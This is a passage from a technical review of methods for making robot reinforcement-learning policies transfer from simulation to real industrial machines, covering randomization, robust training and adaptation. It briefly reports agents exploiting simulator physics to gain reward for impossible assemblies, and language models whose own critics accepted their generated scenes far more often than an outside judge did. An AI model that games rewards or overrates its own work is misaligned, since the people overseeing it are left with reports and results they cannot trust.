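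Memory matters in process plants too, where an action's effects may take many steps to appear. Hein and colleagues at Siemens built the Industrial Benchmark (2017) to reproduce these difficulties without modelling any particular plant. The agent adjusts three steering variables, and its reward falls with consumption and fatigue, with fatigue weighted three times as heavily. An external setpoint, comparable to the load on a turbine, changes the conditions. The agent sees the setpoint but only part of the internal state, and some effects are delayed, so a policy that uses only the current readings lacks information it needs.

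### Narrowing the ranges by measurement and widening them automatically

System identification estimates ξ from measurements on the real machine. In its basic form, an engineer sends the same commands to the machine and the simulator, and searches for the parameters that minimize

Σₜ ( yₜ − ŷₜ(ξ) )²

where yₜ is the measured value at time t and ŷₜ(ξ) is the simulated one. Suppose that repeated commands of 1 mm move the slide by 0.93 mm on average, with a standard error of 0.02 mm. The engineer can then train with b between about 0.87 and 0.99 instead of between 0.5 and 4.

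That narrow range describes the machine on the day of the measurement. If the belt is likely to lose another tenth of its response before the next service, the lower limit should be about 0.78. Engineers therefore combine identification with randomization, widening the measured range to cover the wear and variation they expect before they measure again.

The snap hooks in the cabinet experiment show what identification involves in practice. The simulator, MuJoCo, computes contacts between rigid bodies and has no built-in model of a bending hook, so Lämmle and colleagues added one from beam theory. The sideways force needed to bend a hook of length l by a distance f is

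F_Q = 3·E·I·f / l³

where E is the stiffness of the plastic and I depends on the hook's cross-section. The force that the robot must apply in the joining direction is

F_J = F_Q · (μ + tan α) / (1 − μ·tan α)

where μ is the friction coefficient and α the angle of the hook's sloping face. For a 20° slope, ignoring the extra tilt as the hook bends, an increase in μ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the joining force by about 47%.

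The team measured the joining force and the sideways force on 27 combinations of hook shape, angle and height. The calculated joining force agreed closely with the measurements, but the calculated sideways force was 1.9 to 2.1 times too high. They halved it in the model, which brought the mean error below 3 N for every hook. This was accurate enough for their training. They did not establish why the correction was needed, but suspected the model's parameters, errors in position, the flexibility of the lightweight robot and moisture in the plastic. If moisture is responsible, the right factor may change with the humidity of the hall, so a correction fitted on one day may not hold all year.

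Greater accuracy can also slow a simulation. A simulated hook with two hinges reproduced the forces better than one with a single hinge, but ran at 0.58 times real-time speed. A faster method computed the force from how far the hook and rail overlapped, and ran at about nine to eleven times real-time speed. However, it required the simulator to let solid parts pass into each other, which a learning agent can exploit to earn rewards for impossible assemblies. Lämmle and colleagues therefore penalized sudden jumps in the overlap.

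When measurements are missing, software can set the ranges during training. OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization for its Rubik's cube work in 2019. Each range starts as a single value. In some episodes, the software sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy performs there. If the average performance is above an upper threshold, the range widens by a small step, so the policy meets harder conditions only after it can handle easier ones. If the average is below a lower threshold, the range shrinks.

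The final ranges also measure how much physical change the policy can tolerate. For a slide with a fixed gain k, widening would stop close to b = 2/k. But the procedure widens whichever ranges the policy can learn to handle. A policy may end up tolerating four times the expected friction but hardly any change in clearance, so someone still has to compare the final ranges with the changes expected in the plant.

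### Results on real assembly tasks

Among industrial tasks, policies trained in simulation have the clearest record in assembly. In 2023, Tang and colleagues presented IndustReal, which trained policies in simulation to insert pegs, mesh gears and plug in connectors. IndustReal gave less weight to simulated episodes in which the parts overlapped, so that the policy would not learn from false physics. On the real robot, it added each commanded movement to the previous target instead of to the arm's measured position. Unfinished movements then accumulated until the arm overcame friction, much as error accumulates under integral action in a conventional controller.

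Lämmle and colleagues list success rates of 76.7% for pegs, 92.5% for gears and 85.0% for connectors in work by Tang and colleagues on these three tasks. They also cite a peg insertion method by Chen and colleagues that succeeded in up to 90% of simulated attempts but only 63.3% to 83.3% of real ones, which shows a sim-to-real gap. By 2026, *InsertAnything* had reached a 95.0% success rate on its real tasks. The parts, clearances and position errors differ between these experiments, so the figures do not show a clear trend, but they show that training in simulation has repeatedly produced policies that work on real hardware.

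The cabinet experiment tested physical displacement more systematically. Its policy chooses among predefined force-controlled movements, called skills, and sets parameters such as speed, contact force and angle of rotation. One skill brings the terminal to the rail, another slides it until its fixed hook catches, and another pivots it until the flexible hook snaps in. If the first attempt fails, the policy receives the new position and forces and can choose again, up to six times.

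Lämmle and colleagues moved the trained policies to a UR10e arm without further training and carried out 1,034 real assemblies. An adjustable mount shifted the rail by up to 5 mm and turned it by up to 8°, well beyond the 3° used in training. The success rate was 100% at many settings, stayed high up to 6° and fell at 8°. The robot usually needed only the minimum number of skills. Most outliers occurred because the terminal slipped in the gripper, but the policy could usually correct the slip with one more skill.

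The policies tolerated rotation better on the real robot than in simulation, where success had already dropped to 90–95% at 2°. The team attributes this to the real plastic, which flexed and absorbed some of the misalignment. The simulator also counted an assembly as successful only if the terminal was within 1° of its correct angle. The simulator underestimated the policies' robustness here, but a simulator could overestimate it in another task.

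In both settings, the policies handled shifts better than rotations. A policy can locate the rail by touch, but the contact forces give it little information about the rail's angle. Lämmle and colleagues suggest adding a camera for larger rotations. Randomizing a parameter is thus much less useful when the policy cannot sense or infer it.

Some policies also worked on terminals they had not been trained on. Those trained on stiff terminals worked on more flexible ones, but transfer in the other direction was limited, because a policy that has learned to push gently may not push hard enough. A manufacturer with many terminal variants would probably get the best results by training on the stiffest.

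In the experiment, training varied only the rail's position and angle and the sensor noise, while the hook's stiffness and friction stayed fixed within each run. The results are therefore good evidence of tolerance to misplaced rails, but much weaker evidence of tolerance to a new batch of plastic or a humid summer.

### Visual variables on an industrial arm

Experiments on domain randomization often vary the visual input but leave the physics unchanged. In *Learning more with the same effort*, Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2023) trained two agents to move the gripper of a simulated ABB IRB120, a small industrial arm, to a red cube. Each agent received only a 64 by 64 pixel camera image and trained for 70 million steps. One trained with the camera fixed at 180° around the vertical axis and −30° in elevation. For the other, the camera moved between episodes within a range of 40° around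 the arm and 20° in elevation.

The team then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes at each of 153 camera positions, which covered an area four times as large as the randomized one. An episode counted as a success if the gripper came within 10 cm of the cube.

| | Fixed camera | Randomized camera |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until performance levelled off | about 35 million | about 40 million |
| Training time | 14 hours | 15 hours |
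| Horizontal angles with over 90% success | 165° to 195° | about 155° to 210° |
| Vertical angles with over 90% success | −35° to −25° | about −40° to −25° |
| Largest miss | 48 cm | 81 cm |

Randomization raised success by about 25 percentage points on average, and by more than 80 points from some positions. It changed little close to the original camera position, where the fixed agent already did well. An improved average can still hide worse performance in some conditions. At the lowest camera angle, −10°, the randomized agent did worse than the fixed one and had its largest miss. Güitta-López and colleagues suggest that it got less practice at judging depth because the same number of training steps was spread over more situations.

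Güitta López (2024), in *Efficiently Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning Experience to Industrial Assets*, extended the design to vary the target's colour, shape and size, the ground and background colours, and random pixel noise. Size and shape are physical properties, but the arm only has to approach the target, not grip it, so varying them mainly alters the image. She left the robot itself unchanged because changing its form could make the simulated task unsolvable. That is a good reason not to vary link lengths, but it applies less to joint friction or motor strength. The two studies therefore support using randomization to prepare for a knocked camera or a repainted part, but they do not show how well the same arm would work with a worn joint.

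### Do wide ranges make a policy cautious or untrainable?

Critics object that a policy trained for many conditions performs well in none of them. The slide example partly supports this objection, since on the nominal machine the cautious gain of 0.4 takes six steps where a specialized gain takes one. The extra steps delay every part, even on days when nothing has changed. Training can also fail altogether if the ranges are too wide. If half of the simulated motors are too weak to move the part, the agent fails in those episodes whatever it does and learns little from the rewards.

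In the camera experiment, randomization added one hour of training and did not noticeably reduce success near the original camera position. This seems to answer the objection for visual randomization, but it is little evidence of how physical randomization would affect training time or success. When the camera moves, the cube stays in the same place, so the correct arm movement does not change and the policy has to learn to ignore the camera angle. With a heavier part or a weaker motor, the correct command may change, and the policy has to respond to the difference.

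Memory works better, because a policy that can infer ξ does not have to compromise between all its possible values. On the slide, a policy with memory finishes in two steps across the whole range, one more than the specialist takes on a nominal machine. Identification helps by removing settings that the real machine cannot have. Automatic widening makes training easier by postponing the hardest settings until the policy can learn from them.

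Designers can also simplify the actions. Güitta López trained the same agent once to command joint torques and once to command joint angles, with a conventional controller producing the movement. Its performance levelled off after about 30 million steps with torques and 8 million with angles. The skills in the cabinet experiment simplify the actions further, and those policies succeeded consistently in simulation after about 45,000 skill executions. However, a policy can only do what the controller or skills allow, as with the trajectory planner in NovPhy.

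These replies answer most of the objection when the policy can discover the relevant physics early and safely. Otherwise, caution is often the right response to uncertainty. For example, a robot that might be holding a steel or a glass part should move slowly until it has identified which. Güitta López herself limits the claim for randomization to distributions that are not too wide.

### Changes of kind after training

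Domain randomization varies a list of numerical parameters in the simulator. If the list includes joint friction, the simulator can raise it a hundredfold, but changing friction cannot put a protective cap on a connector or remove a screw from a tray. A novelty generator can make such changes because it alters the structure of the simulated world after training has ended, by adding an object, a contact or a rule, jamming a joint, or leaving out a part. Randomization is mainly a training method, whereas a novelty generator tests the agent on changes that its training did not include.

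*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents such a generator for a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. It describes the world by its layout, objects, recipes for turning some objects into others, and available actions, with their effects and costs. A novelty is a function that takes this description and returns a changed one, and several novelties can be combined. In the test task, an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick in 13 stages.

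The test has four phases. The agent trains in the normal world, the generator introduces the change, the agent trains further in the changed world, and the experimenters measure its final performance. They also measure success after the change but before the agent adapts, which shows how robust the fixed policy is.

The table compares two agents over ten training runs each. One is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 4 million steps. The other follows a symbolic plan and uses reinforcement learning only when a step of the plan fails. Both succeeded every time before the change.

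| Change | Immediate loss, network (points) | Immediate loss, planner (points) | Steps to adapt, network | Steps to adapt, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 100 | 69 | 114,240 | 68,160 |
| The trader deals only from one cell away | 94 | 50 | 350,880 | 96,480 |
| A fence surrounds every oak log | 100 | 41 | 701,760 | 66,400 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 100 | 100 | 127,200 | 252,000 |
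| A chest contains all the ingredients | 1 | no failure to react to | 24,000 | no adaptation needed |

In the grid-world crafting task, the agent's success fell to zero when a fence was added, even though what the network had learned about crafting was still valid and the agent only had to break the fence first. A connector with its protective cap still on could cause the same problem in a factory. A grid world has no forces, masses or clearances, so the sizes of these losses do not carry over to a plant. The procedure of changing the simulation and measuring the loss does carry over. The experiments by Jo and colleagues, in which a locked joint reduced an arm's success to zero, show that a physics simulator can also produce such changes.

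Supporters of simulation reply, correctly, that any change someone can think of can be added to the next round of training. Once added, though, the change no longer tests how the policy handles the unexpected. A team that wants to test this has to keep some changes out of training, and preferably have other people invent them, though the test will still cover only what those people imagined.

### Simulated factories that are not reset

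Most simulators, including NovelGym, restore the scene after every episode, so they leave out physical changes that carry over from one job to the next. In a factory, a dropped part stays on the floor, a badly placed box tilts the next one, and racks fill up. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework from Holiday Robotics, runs simulated industrial jobs one after another without resetting the scene. Its seven tasks include loading boxes onto a conveyor, filling racks, tending a press and sorting items by barcode. The benchmark counts completed, failed and unfinished jobs, and records throughput, time per job and motor energy.

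Small failure rates matter more when a robot does many jobs in a scene that is not reset between them. If each job independently had a 95% chance of success, the robot would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. At 99%, it would do so 82% of the time. In a persistent scene, however, the jobs are not independent, and a single dropped box could spoil several later jobs. Tests that reset the scene after each attempt cannot measure this effect.

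The design lies between randomization and a novelty generator. Engineers prepare variants of each scene with different objects, placements and physical parameters, and fix them before testing. The state then changes during each run, partly because of the policy's own mistakes. The simulator also models heat, electrical limits and friction in the motors and transmissions, so it could in principle represent a drive that changes over a long shift.

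In one experiment, a simulated robot hand had to lift a heavy battery under two solvers, the routines that calculate contact forces and motion. With the same starting position and commanded movements, the hand succeeded in all 20 attempts under a simulation framework's own solver and in at most 1 of 20 under MuJoCo's. This shows that changing the solver can matter as much as a large physical change, and training on random parameters in one simulator doesn't test for that difference. The experiment doesn't show which solver is more realistic, because the framework's developers had tuned the grasp on their own solver. Whether even a calibrated simulator predicts the behaviour of a real plant is a separate question.

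Simulated failures may cost nothing, but building the simulator takes work, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* tried using language models for part of it. When GPT-6.1 Sol planned scenes for ten industrial tasks, its own automated critic accepted one. Claude Sonnet 5.5's own critic accepted seven of its scenes, but when another model judged a new set of them, it accepted only three. Missing equipment was a common obstacle, and in one case a teapot was used in place of a vise-like fixture.

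The tests need checking as well as the scenes. In conveyor loading, the starting area was drawn too wide, so the simulator recorded four completed jobs without any robot action. A trial run with the robot switched off exposed the error. For a box-moving task, automatic checks and revisions raised the number of usable tests from 6 to all 12, but corrected none of the 21 cases where a test had misjudged a recorded attempt. Asking a simulated user what counted as success resolved these cases. The developers have run the job-level tests only with scripted movements and have not compared learned policies over long runs, so the benchmark cannot yet show whether randomized training keeps a policy reliable through a shift.

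## The case for training against the worst case within stated limits

As the slide example showed, training for a high average return can select a policy that fails under rare conditions. Engineers in other fields seldom accept an average as a rating. A crane's rated load, for example, is one the crane can lift every time. Supporters of worst-case training want a similar rating for a learned policy, a minimum expected return that holds as long as the physical parameters stay within listed limits.

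A buyer can compare the stated limits with the plant's tolerances, and a maintenance team can stop the machine when a measured parameter goes outside those limits. Average performance is harder to use this way because it holds only for one mix of conditions, and next month's mix may differ.

### A robot that can carry parts fast or slowly

Suppose a robot carries parts from a tray to a press. Some parts arrive with oil on them, which the robot cannot sense. It receives a reward for each part it holds on to and a penalty for each one it drops.

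| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a held part | 10 | 7 |
| Reward for a dropped part | −40 | −40 |
| Dry parts dropped | 2% | 0.5% |
| Oily parts dropped | 12% | 2% |
| Expected value, dry | 9.0 | 6.77 |
| Expected value, oily | 4.0 | 6.06 |

The expected value of the fast movement with dry parts is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9.0. Nominal training assumes dry parts and selects the fast movement. Worst-case training selects the slow movement because the lower value in its column is 6.06, compared with 4.0 for the fast movement.

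When a robot is trained on the average, the movement it learns depends on the share q of oily parts in the simulator. The fast movement averages 9.0 − 5.0q and the slow one about 6.77 − 0.71q, so the slow one averages more only when more than about 52% of parts are oily. Training in a simulator with a tenth of its parts oily would therefore produce a fast robot that averages 8.5. If the supplier then changes its washing process and every part arrives oily for a week, its average falls to 4.0. At one part every thirty seconds, the robot drops about 14 parts an hour, compared with 2 or 3 when all parts are dry. The slow robot never averages more than 2.4 drops an hour, whatever the share of oily parts.

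Slow movement lowers the reward by about 2.2 on every dry part. If a tenth of the parts are oily, the average loss is about 1.8 per part. If that share is known and steady, and the penalty of 40 covers the full cost of a drop, the slow robot wastes money. The case for it depends on the plant not knowing the share of oily parts, bad conditions lasting long enough to do harm, or the reward leaving out costs such as a damaged press.

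The choice of movement also depends on what "worst" means. The fast movement's largest regret is 2.06, on oily parts, and the slow movement's is 2.24, on dry ones. A designer who minimized the largest regret would choose the fast movement, though the margin is small.

### The robust objective and its Bellman equation

For an uncertainty set U, worst-case training looks for the policy π that achieves

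max over π of [ min over ξ in U of J(π, ξ) ]

In the example, U contains two settings, dry and oily, and the result is 6.06. The guarantee follows from the definition, since no setting in U can give the policy less than the minimum.

The mathematical theory usually describes the uncertainty through the dynamics themselves. A robust Markov decision process attaches to each state s and action a a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. The modern theory comes largely from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, who solved them with a robust version of the Bellman equation:

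V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

Here V(s) is the best return that the policy can guarantee from state s, r is the reward for the step, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation lacks the inner minimum but is otherwise the same. To solve the robust equation, a program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution.

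Nilim and El Ghaoui say the robust method requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar measured a larger difference in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the technical report that preceded his article. Problems with 500 states took about 8.8 seconds with the robust method and 4.7 with the ordinary one. Problems with 2,000 states took 650 and 136 seconds, though the code was not optimized. The method also needs a list of all the states, and nobody can list every position and contact force of a robot arm.

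### Rectangularity and the caution it adds

The robust Bellman equation is correct only under an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the true distribution of next states for one state and action does not restrict the distribution for any other. The equation needs this assumption because it takes the minimum separately in each state. In a real machine, these distributions are linked because the same friction coefficient applies in every state where the gripper holds the part.

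Suppose that oil makes a part harder to carry but easier to press into a tight fixture.

| | Carried safely | Inserted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry part | 98% | 90% | 88.2% |
| Oily part | 88% | 99% | 87.1% |
| Rectangular worst case | 88% | 90% | 79.2% |

The bottom row describes a part that is oily in the gripper and dry in the fixture. No such part exists, but a rectangular set includes it, so the guaranteed success rate is 8 percentage points too low. Training may then make the agent slower in order to protect against this case.

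Rectangularity also removes any benefit from learning about the machine during operation. If the physics may change freely at every step, how one oily part slips doesn't help predict how the next will, so a robot has no reason to slow down after the first slip. Iyengar proved that under this assumption a policy that uses only the current state does as well as any policy with memory. Memory does help when the physics is unknown but fixed, as with the policies that inferred a slide's response from its first movement.

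Iyengar showed that, for policies without memory, it makes no difference whether the physics stays fixed or changes between visits to the same state. To judge whether it is reasonable to treat visits as independent, he suggests comparing how quickly conditions change with how soon a state is revisited. The assumption is reasonable in a road network, where traffic has time to change before a vehicle returns to the same junction, but in a data network a packet can return long before conditions have changed. By the same test, oil that varies from part to part suits the assumption better than gearbox wear, which is effectively constant over a shift.

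In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui say that the problem with fixed but unknown dynamics seems hard to solve. So they assume the dynamics can change and solve that version instead, which gives a cautious bound on the fixed one. With discounting, the gap between the two shrinks towards zero as the time horizon grows.

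Later work relaxes rectangularity in more physical ways. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) surveys several of the resulting uncertainty sets. In one kind, a few shared factors determine the transitions in all states, as one friction coefficient would. Another, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many deviations can occur.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows with a counterexample that adding a separate safety limit makes memory useful again, even with rectangular sets. Two histories can lead to the same state with different amounts of the safety allowance used, and the best action then depends on the history. A robot with a limit on total contact force over a job would have to keep a running total of that force.

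### Training against a disturbing agent

For neural policies on continuous tasks, researchers replace the exact minimum with a second learning agent, the adversary. Pinto and colleagues introduced the best-known version, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017.

1. The designer chooses where the adversary may push the simulated robot, and how hard.
2. The policy trains for a number of rounds against the current adversary.
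3. The policy is then frozen while the adversary trains, with the policy's loss as its reward.
4. The two steps alternate until neither side improves much.

The adversary learns to push where the policy is weakest, for example on the gripper just as it changes direction, a moment that random disturbances would rarely hit. Pinto and colleagues argued that forces can also represent errors in the simulator's physics, and their simulated walking robots tolerated changes in mass and friction better after this training.

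A force limit is an imperfect substitute for limits on ξ. A limit of 5 newtons on the gripper covers about half a kilogram of unexpected weight while the arm is still, but it doesn't help in choosing a tolerance for a socket's clearance. An engineer who wants limits in terms of ξ has to translate the force limit for each parameter, and this isn't possible for some parameters.

Searching for the worst case can also cause training to fail. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) lists unstable training, oscillation and robustness only to a narrow range of disturbances among the known problems. If the adversary is too strong early on, the policy fails in every episode and learns little. If the adversary settles on one type of disturbance, the policy may learn to counter only that type. To address this, Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) trained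 against a population of adversaries.

A trained adversary may also miss the most harmful disturbance. The lowest return seen in training would then be higher than the true worst case, so it is not a guaranteed bound. The guarantee from the robust Bellman equation does not apply to a neural policy unless someone verifies it separately. Tests beyond the stated limits are also useful, because a policy could fail abruptly just outside them. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which bases its training on the ratio of cost to disturbance, trained adversarial methods with forces of up to 2.5 or 5 units and then tested them with forces of up to 6.

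### Between the average and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of cases. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Suppose a tenth of the parts are oily. The worst fifth of conditions is then half oily and half dry, and the fast movement averages 6.5 there against 6.41 for the slow one. In the worst tenth, which is all oily, the slow movement averages 6.06 and the fast one 4.0. The slow movement becomes the better choice when α falls below about 19%.

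Rajeswaran and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots in 2016. Their method, EPOpt, draws many physical settings, runs the policy in each, and updates it using only the episodes with the lowest returns.

Designers have to decide whether the tail consists of physical settings or single outcomes. Even when all parts are dry, the worst 5% of single outcomes includes every drop. The fast movement averages −10 over that tail and the slow one 2.3, so CVaR over outcomes selects slow movement even though the physics never changes. The resulting policy guards against chance drops, and any tolerance of oil is incidental.

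Distributional robustness limits how far the probabilities may move from an estimate. If the estimated share of oily parts is 10% and the limit lets it rise to 30%, fast movement still has the higher value in the worst permitted mix (7.5, compared with 6.55 for slow movement). If the limit allows 60%, slow movement has the higher value (6.34, compared with 6.0).

Researchers often measure the distance between distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖p̂), which is zero when the distribution p equals the estimate p̂ and grows as they move apart. For a limit ε, the worst expected value is

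min E_p[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) · log E_p̂[ e^(−ηV) ] − ε/η }

The left side requires a search over every distribution within the limit, while the right side requires a search over only one number, η, which determines how much extra weight the low values receive. Taking the lowest of m equally likely samples corresponds to a limit of log m, or about 4.6 for 100 samples. If ε is smaller than that, using the lowest sample is more cautious than the designer asked for.

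Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict η for each state. Their method also keeps a collection of simulated machines with different physical parameters. Unlike domain randomization, it gives more weight to the machines on which the current policy performs badly. They report that their method outperforms other robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training range.

### Robust-Gymnasium

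Papers on robust training often test a method on the kind of disturbance it was built for. To allow broader comparisons, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks, from walking robots to arms and dexterous hands. The benchmark can disturb the state or reward the agent observes, the action the agent sends, and the dynamics or layout of the environment. The disturbances can be random or chosen by an adversary, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

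Gu and colleagues ran ten algorithms, grouped by purpose.

| Group | Algorithms | What happened under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | PPO, SAC | Reward fell quickly as noise in states or actions grew |
| Robust | OMPO | Reward fell markedly when gravity and wind, or the robot's body shape, kept changing |
| Robust | RSC, ATLA, DBC | RSC stayed the most stable when a door or an object to be lifted was altered |
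| Safe | PCRPO, CRPO | CRPO degraded quickly, while PCRPO held up better |
| Several agents | MAPPO, IPPO | Both lost reward when states, actions or rewards were disturbed |

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 reduced PPO's reward on a simulated running robot more when it first appeared in testing than when it had also been present in training. In one test, PCRPO achieved a higher reward with disturbances than without, so mild disturbance during training may sometimes help. A language model acting as an adversary altered the state that a four-legged robot's policy observed, which reduced the reward more than uniform noise in the same range did.

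The physical tests were demanding. Gravity varied between roughly normal and twice normal for the four-legged robot, and a hopping robot's torso length ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. OMPO lost much of its reward even though it was designed for shifting dynamics. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether the robust objective works. ATLA trains against false observations, RSC targets misleading correlations, and DBC learns a compact description of the state, but none of these algorithms maximizes the lowest return over a stated set of dynamics.

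### Results on real robots

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta ran an early physical test in *Supervision via Competition* (2017). A robot learned to grasp objects while an adversary tried to make it lose them by shaking the held object or snatching at it with the other arm. The robot then grasped 82% of new objects, compared with 68% for one trained without an adversary. This is the closest real counterpart to the slipping parts. Adversarial training also improved ordinary performance in this test, probably because shaking exposed weak grasps that had looked successful.

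*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a newer hardware experiment, tested misleading images rather than physical changes. It placed printed patterns designed to confuse the policy in view of a tabletop arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks in each condition. Average success fell from 68.0% to 20.3%. Adversarial fine-tuning on the same task raised it to 48.5%, and combining corrections learned on two other tasks raised it to 45.8%. Reusing protection across tasks would greatly reduce the training a plant needs. However, the protected policy remained about 20 points below its original level, and the experiment does not show whether similar training would help with a worn joint.

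Policies trained without an adversary can also withstand physical change on real hardware. *RL-100* used demonstrations and ordinary reinforcement learning to train a robot to pour nuts, and the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts when it had to pour water instead. To justify its use, worst-case training would have to produce policies that outperform such policies on the same robot under the same changes. None of these three experiments makes that comparison for a stated range of physical parameters.

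### The price of robustness and tighter sets from data

The oldest criticism of this approach is that it is too cautious. Early robust optimization assumed that every uncertain parameter took its worst value at once, and few practitioners adopted it until researchers found ways to control the caution. *The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim, describes a method in which the designer limits how many parameters can deviate together. Its title became the usual name for the performance lost to caution.

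Iyengar measured this loss in small simulated problems with 100 or 200 states. At each step, the agent could stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. The robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much under the worst probabilities in the set. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states. The random problems were far simpler than a factory, but the result shows that robust behaviour need not be slow everywhere. In the slipping-part example, the loss is larger, about 25% on dry parts, because the robot must choose one of only two speeds for all parts.

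Much of the price depends on the shape and size of the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval represents statistical uncertainty poorly and can produce very conservative policies. Both they and Iyengar prefer sets calculated from data. For an action tried n times in a given state, with observed frequencies p̂, Iyengar's set contains every distribution p with

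D(p‖p̂) ≤ c / (2n)

where c comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on the desired confidence and the number of possible next states. With two outcomes, held or dropped, and 95% confidence, c is 3.84.

Suppose the fast robot has carried 50 parts and dropped one. The set includes drop rates up to about 7%, although the formula is rough with so few drops. At 7%, fast movement is worth about 6.5, less than the 6.77 that slow movement earns at its dry rate of 0.5%, so the worst-case rule selects slow movement. After 1,000 parts and 20 drops, the upper limit is about 2.9%. Fast movement is now worth at least 8.5, more than slow movement could earn even if it never dropped a part, so the rule selects fast movement.

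These data reduce the caution that comes from a small sample, but they do not describe physical changes that the sample missed. If all 1,000 parts were dry, the set covers little beyond dry parts, and a guarantee based on it fails once the oil arrives. Nilim and El Ghaoui's method also accepts a finite list of scenarios, with computing time that grows in proportion to their number. The plant could therefore oil a few hundred parts on purpose, measure how often each speed drops them, and add the result as a second scenario. Even a rough scenario may be worth adding. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's path-planning example, a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time when the uncertainty was only crudely guessed.

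With both scenarios in the set, worst-case training again produces slow movement. The designers can now calculate the gain from removing the oily scenario, for instance by adding a washing station. If washing reliably removes the oil, the robot can move fast and the guaranteed value rises from about 6 to at least 8.5 per part.

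## The case for letting the agent adapt after the change

Randomized training and worst-case training both rely on a list of conditions that someone wrote before the machine went into service. Supporters of adaptation doubt that any such list can be complete. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) argue that randomization and larger datasets help only up to a point, because a robot will eventually meet a situation that nobody foresaw.

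A second argument for adaptation holds even when the list is complete. A single cautious policy loses performance in every condition that doesn't call for caution. The robot that carries possibly oily parts loses 2.23 per dry part if it moves slowly and 2.06 per oily part if it moves fast. An adaptive robot can start fast and slow down once parts begin to fall. Oily parts are six times as likely to fall (12% against 2%), so a few drops are strong evidence of oil. Starting from even odds, the robot needs about 25 oily parts on average, of which three fall, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the parts are oily. It loses about 51 during this delay. A cautious robot loses the same amount by carrying 23 dry parts slowly, which takes less than twelve minutes at one part every thirty seconds.

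If a single dropped part can wreck the press, however, the robot can't afford to learn from drops.

The agent can adapt in three ways. It can keep its weights (the numbers that training sets in its network) and change only its estimate of the physics. It can continue training on the real machine. Or it can retrain in a simulation that has been updated to match the plant.

### Adapting with fixed weights

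The policy with memory already adapted in this way when it measured the slide's response on its first movement. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 for four-legged robots, uses separate networks to estimate the physics and to control the robot.

1. In simulation, a base policy trains with access to the true physical parameters ξ, which an encoder network compresses into a short list of numbers z.
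2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the robot's recent states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
3. On the real robot, where nobody knows ξ, both networks stay fixed. The module keeps updating its estimate of z, and the base policy acts on it.

With rapid motor adaptation, the robot can adjust its gait within a fraction of a second because it needs no further training. However, Xue, Nikonova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* that the base policy must first train on varied masses, friction, terrain and motor strengths. They call such changes "known unknowns". The method therefore avoids the drawbacks of a single cautious policy, but designers must still list the changes to train on in advance.

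Motion also leaves out some useful information. If a robot puts a part in the wrong tray, its movement may look perfect, and only the missing reward reveals the mistake. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave pre-trained vision-language-action models a memory of earlier attempts and their rewards. This memory carries over from one attempt to the next, while the weights stay fixed during operation.

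To use this memory, the added module must learn how behaviour should change after a failure. It trains on ordered records of improving behaviour, using algorithm distillation, a technique Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. Shi and colleagues obtain these records in three ways. They save every round of a reinforcement learning run in simulation, from the poor early attempts to the good final ones. They have an operator correct none of an attempt, then the first third, then two thirds, and finally all of it. They also relabel existing demonstrations, so that placing an adapter in the green plate counts as a failure when the instruction specified the yellow one.

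In simulation, the method raised the average success rate of the model π0.5 from 48.6% to 66.2% on six tasks covered by the training records, and from 53.3% to 60.6% on six uncovered tasks. GRPO, which changes the model's weights, reached 60.8% on the uncovered tasks. Gains on individual uncovered tasks ranged from 3.9 to 12.5 points. With 128 test scenes per task, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the smallest gains may be noise. The uncovered tasks involved different objects and goals, such as stamping a seal, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform with a worn joint.

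### Further training on the real machine

When a change goes beyond what an agent's fixed weights can handle, the agent has to update them. The best-known method for doing this quickly on real robots is HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024. An operator first records a few demonstrations, and the team trains a classifier that recognises success in camera images and supplies the reward. As the robot then practises, the operator briefly takes over whenever it is about to get stuck, and these corrections are added to the training data. Each update uses both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so the training data includes useful examples from the start.

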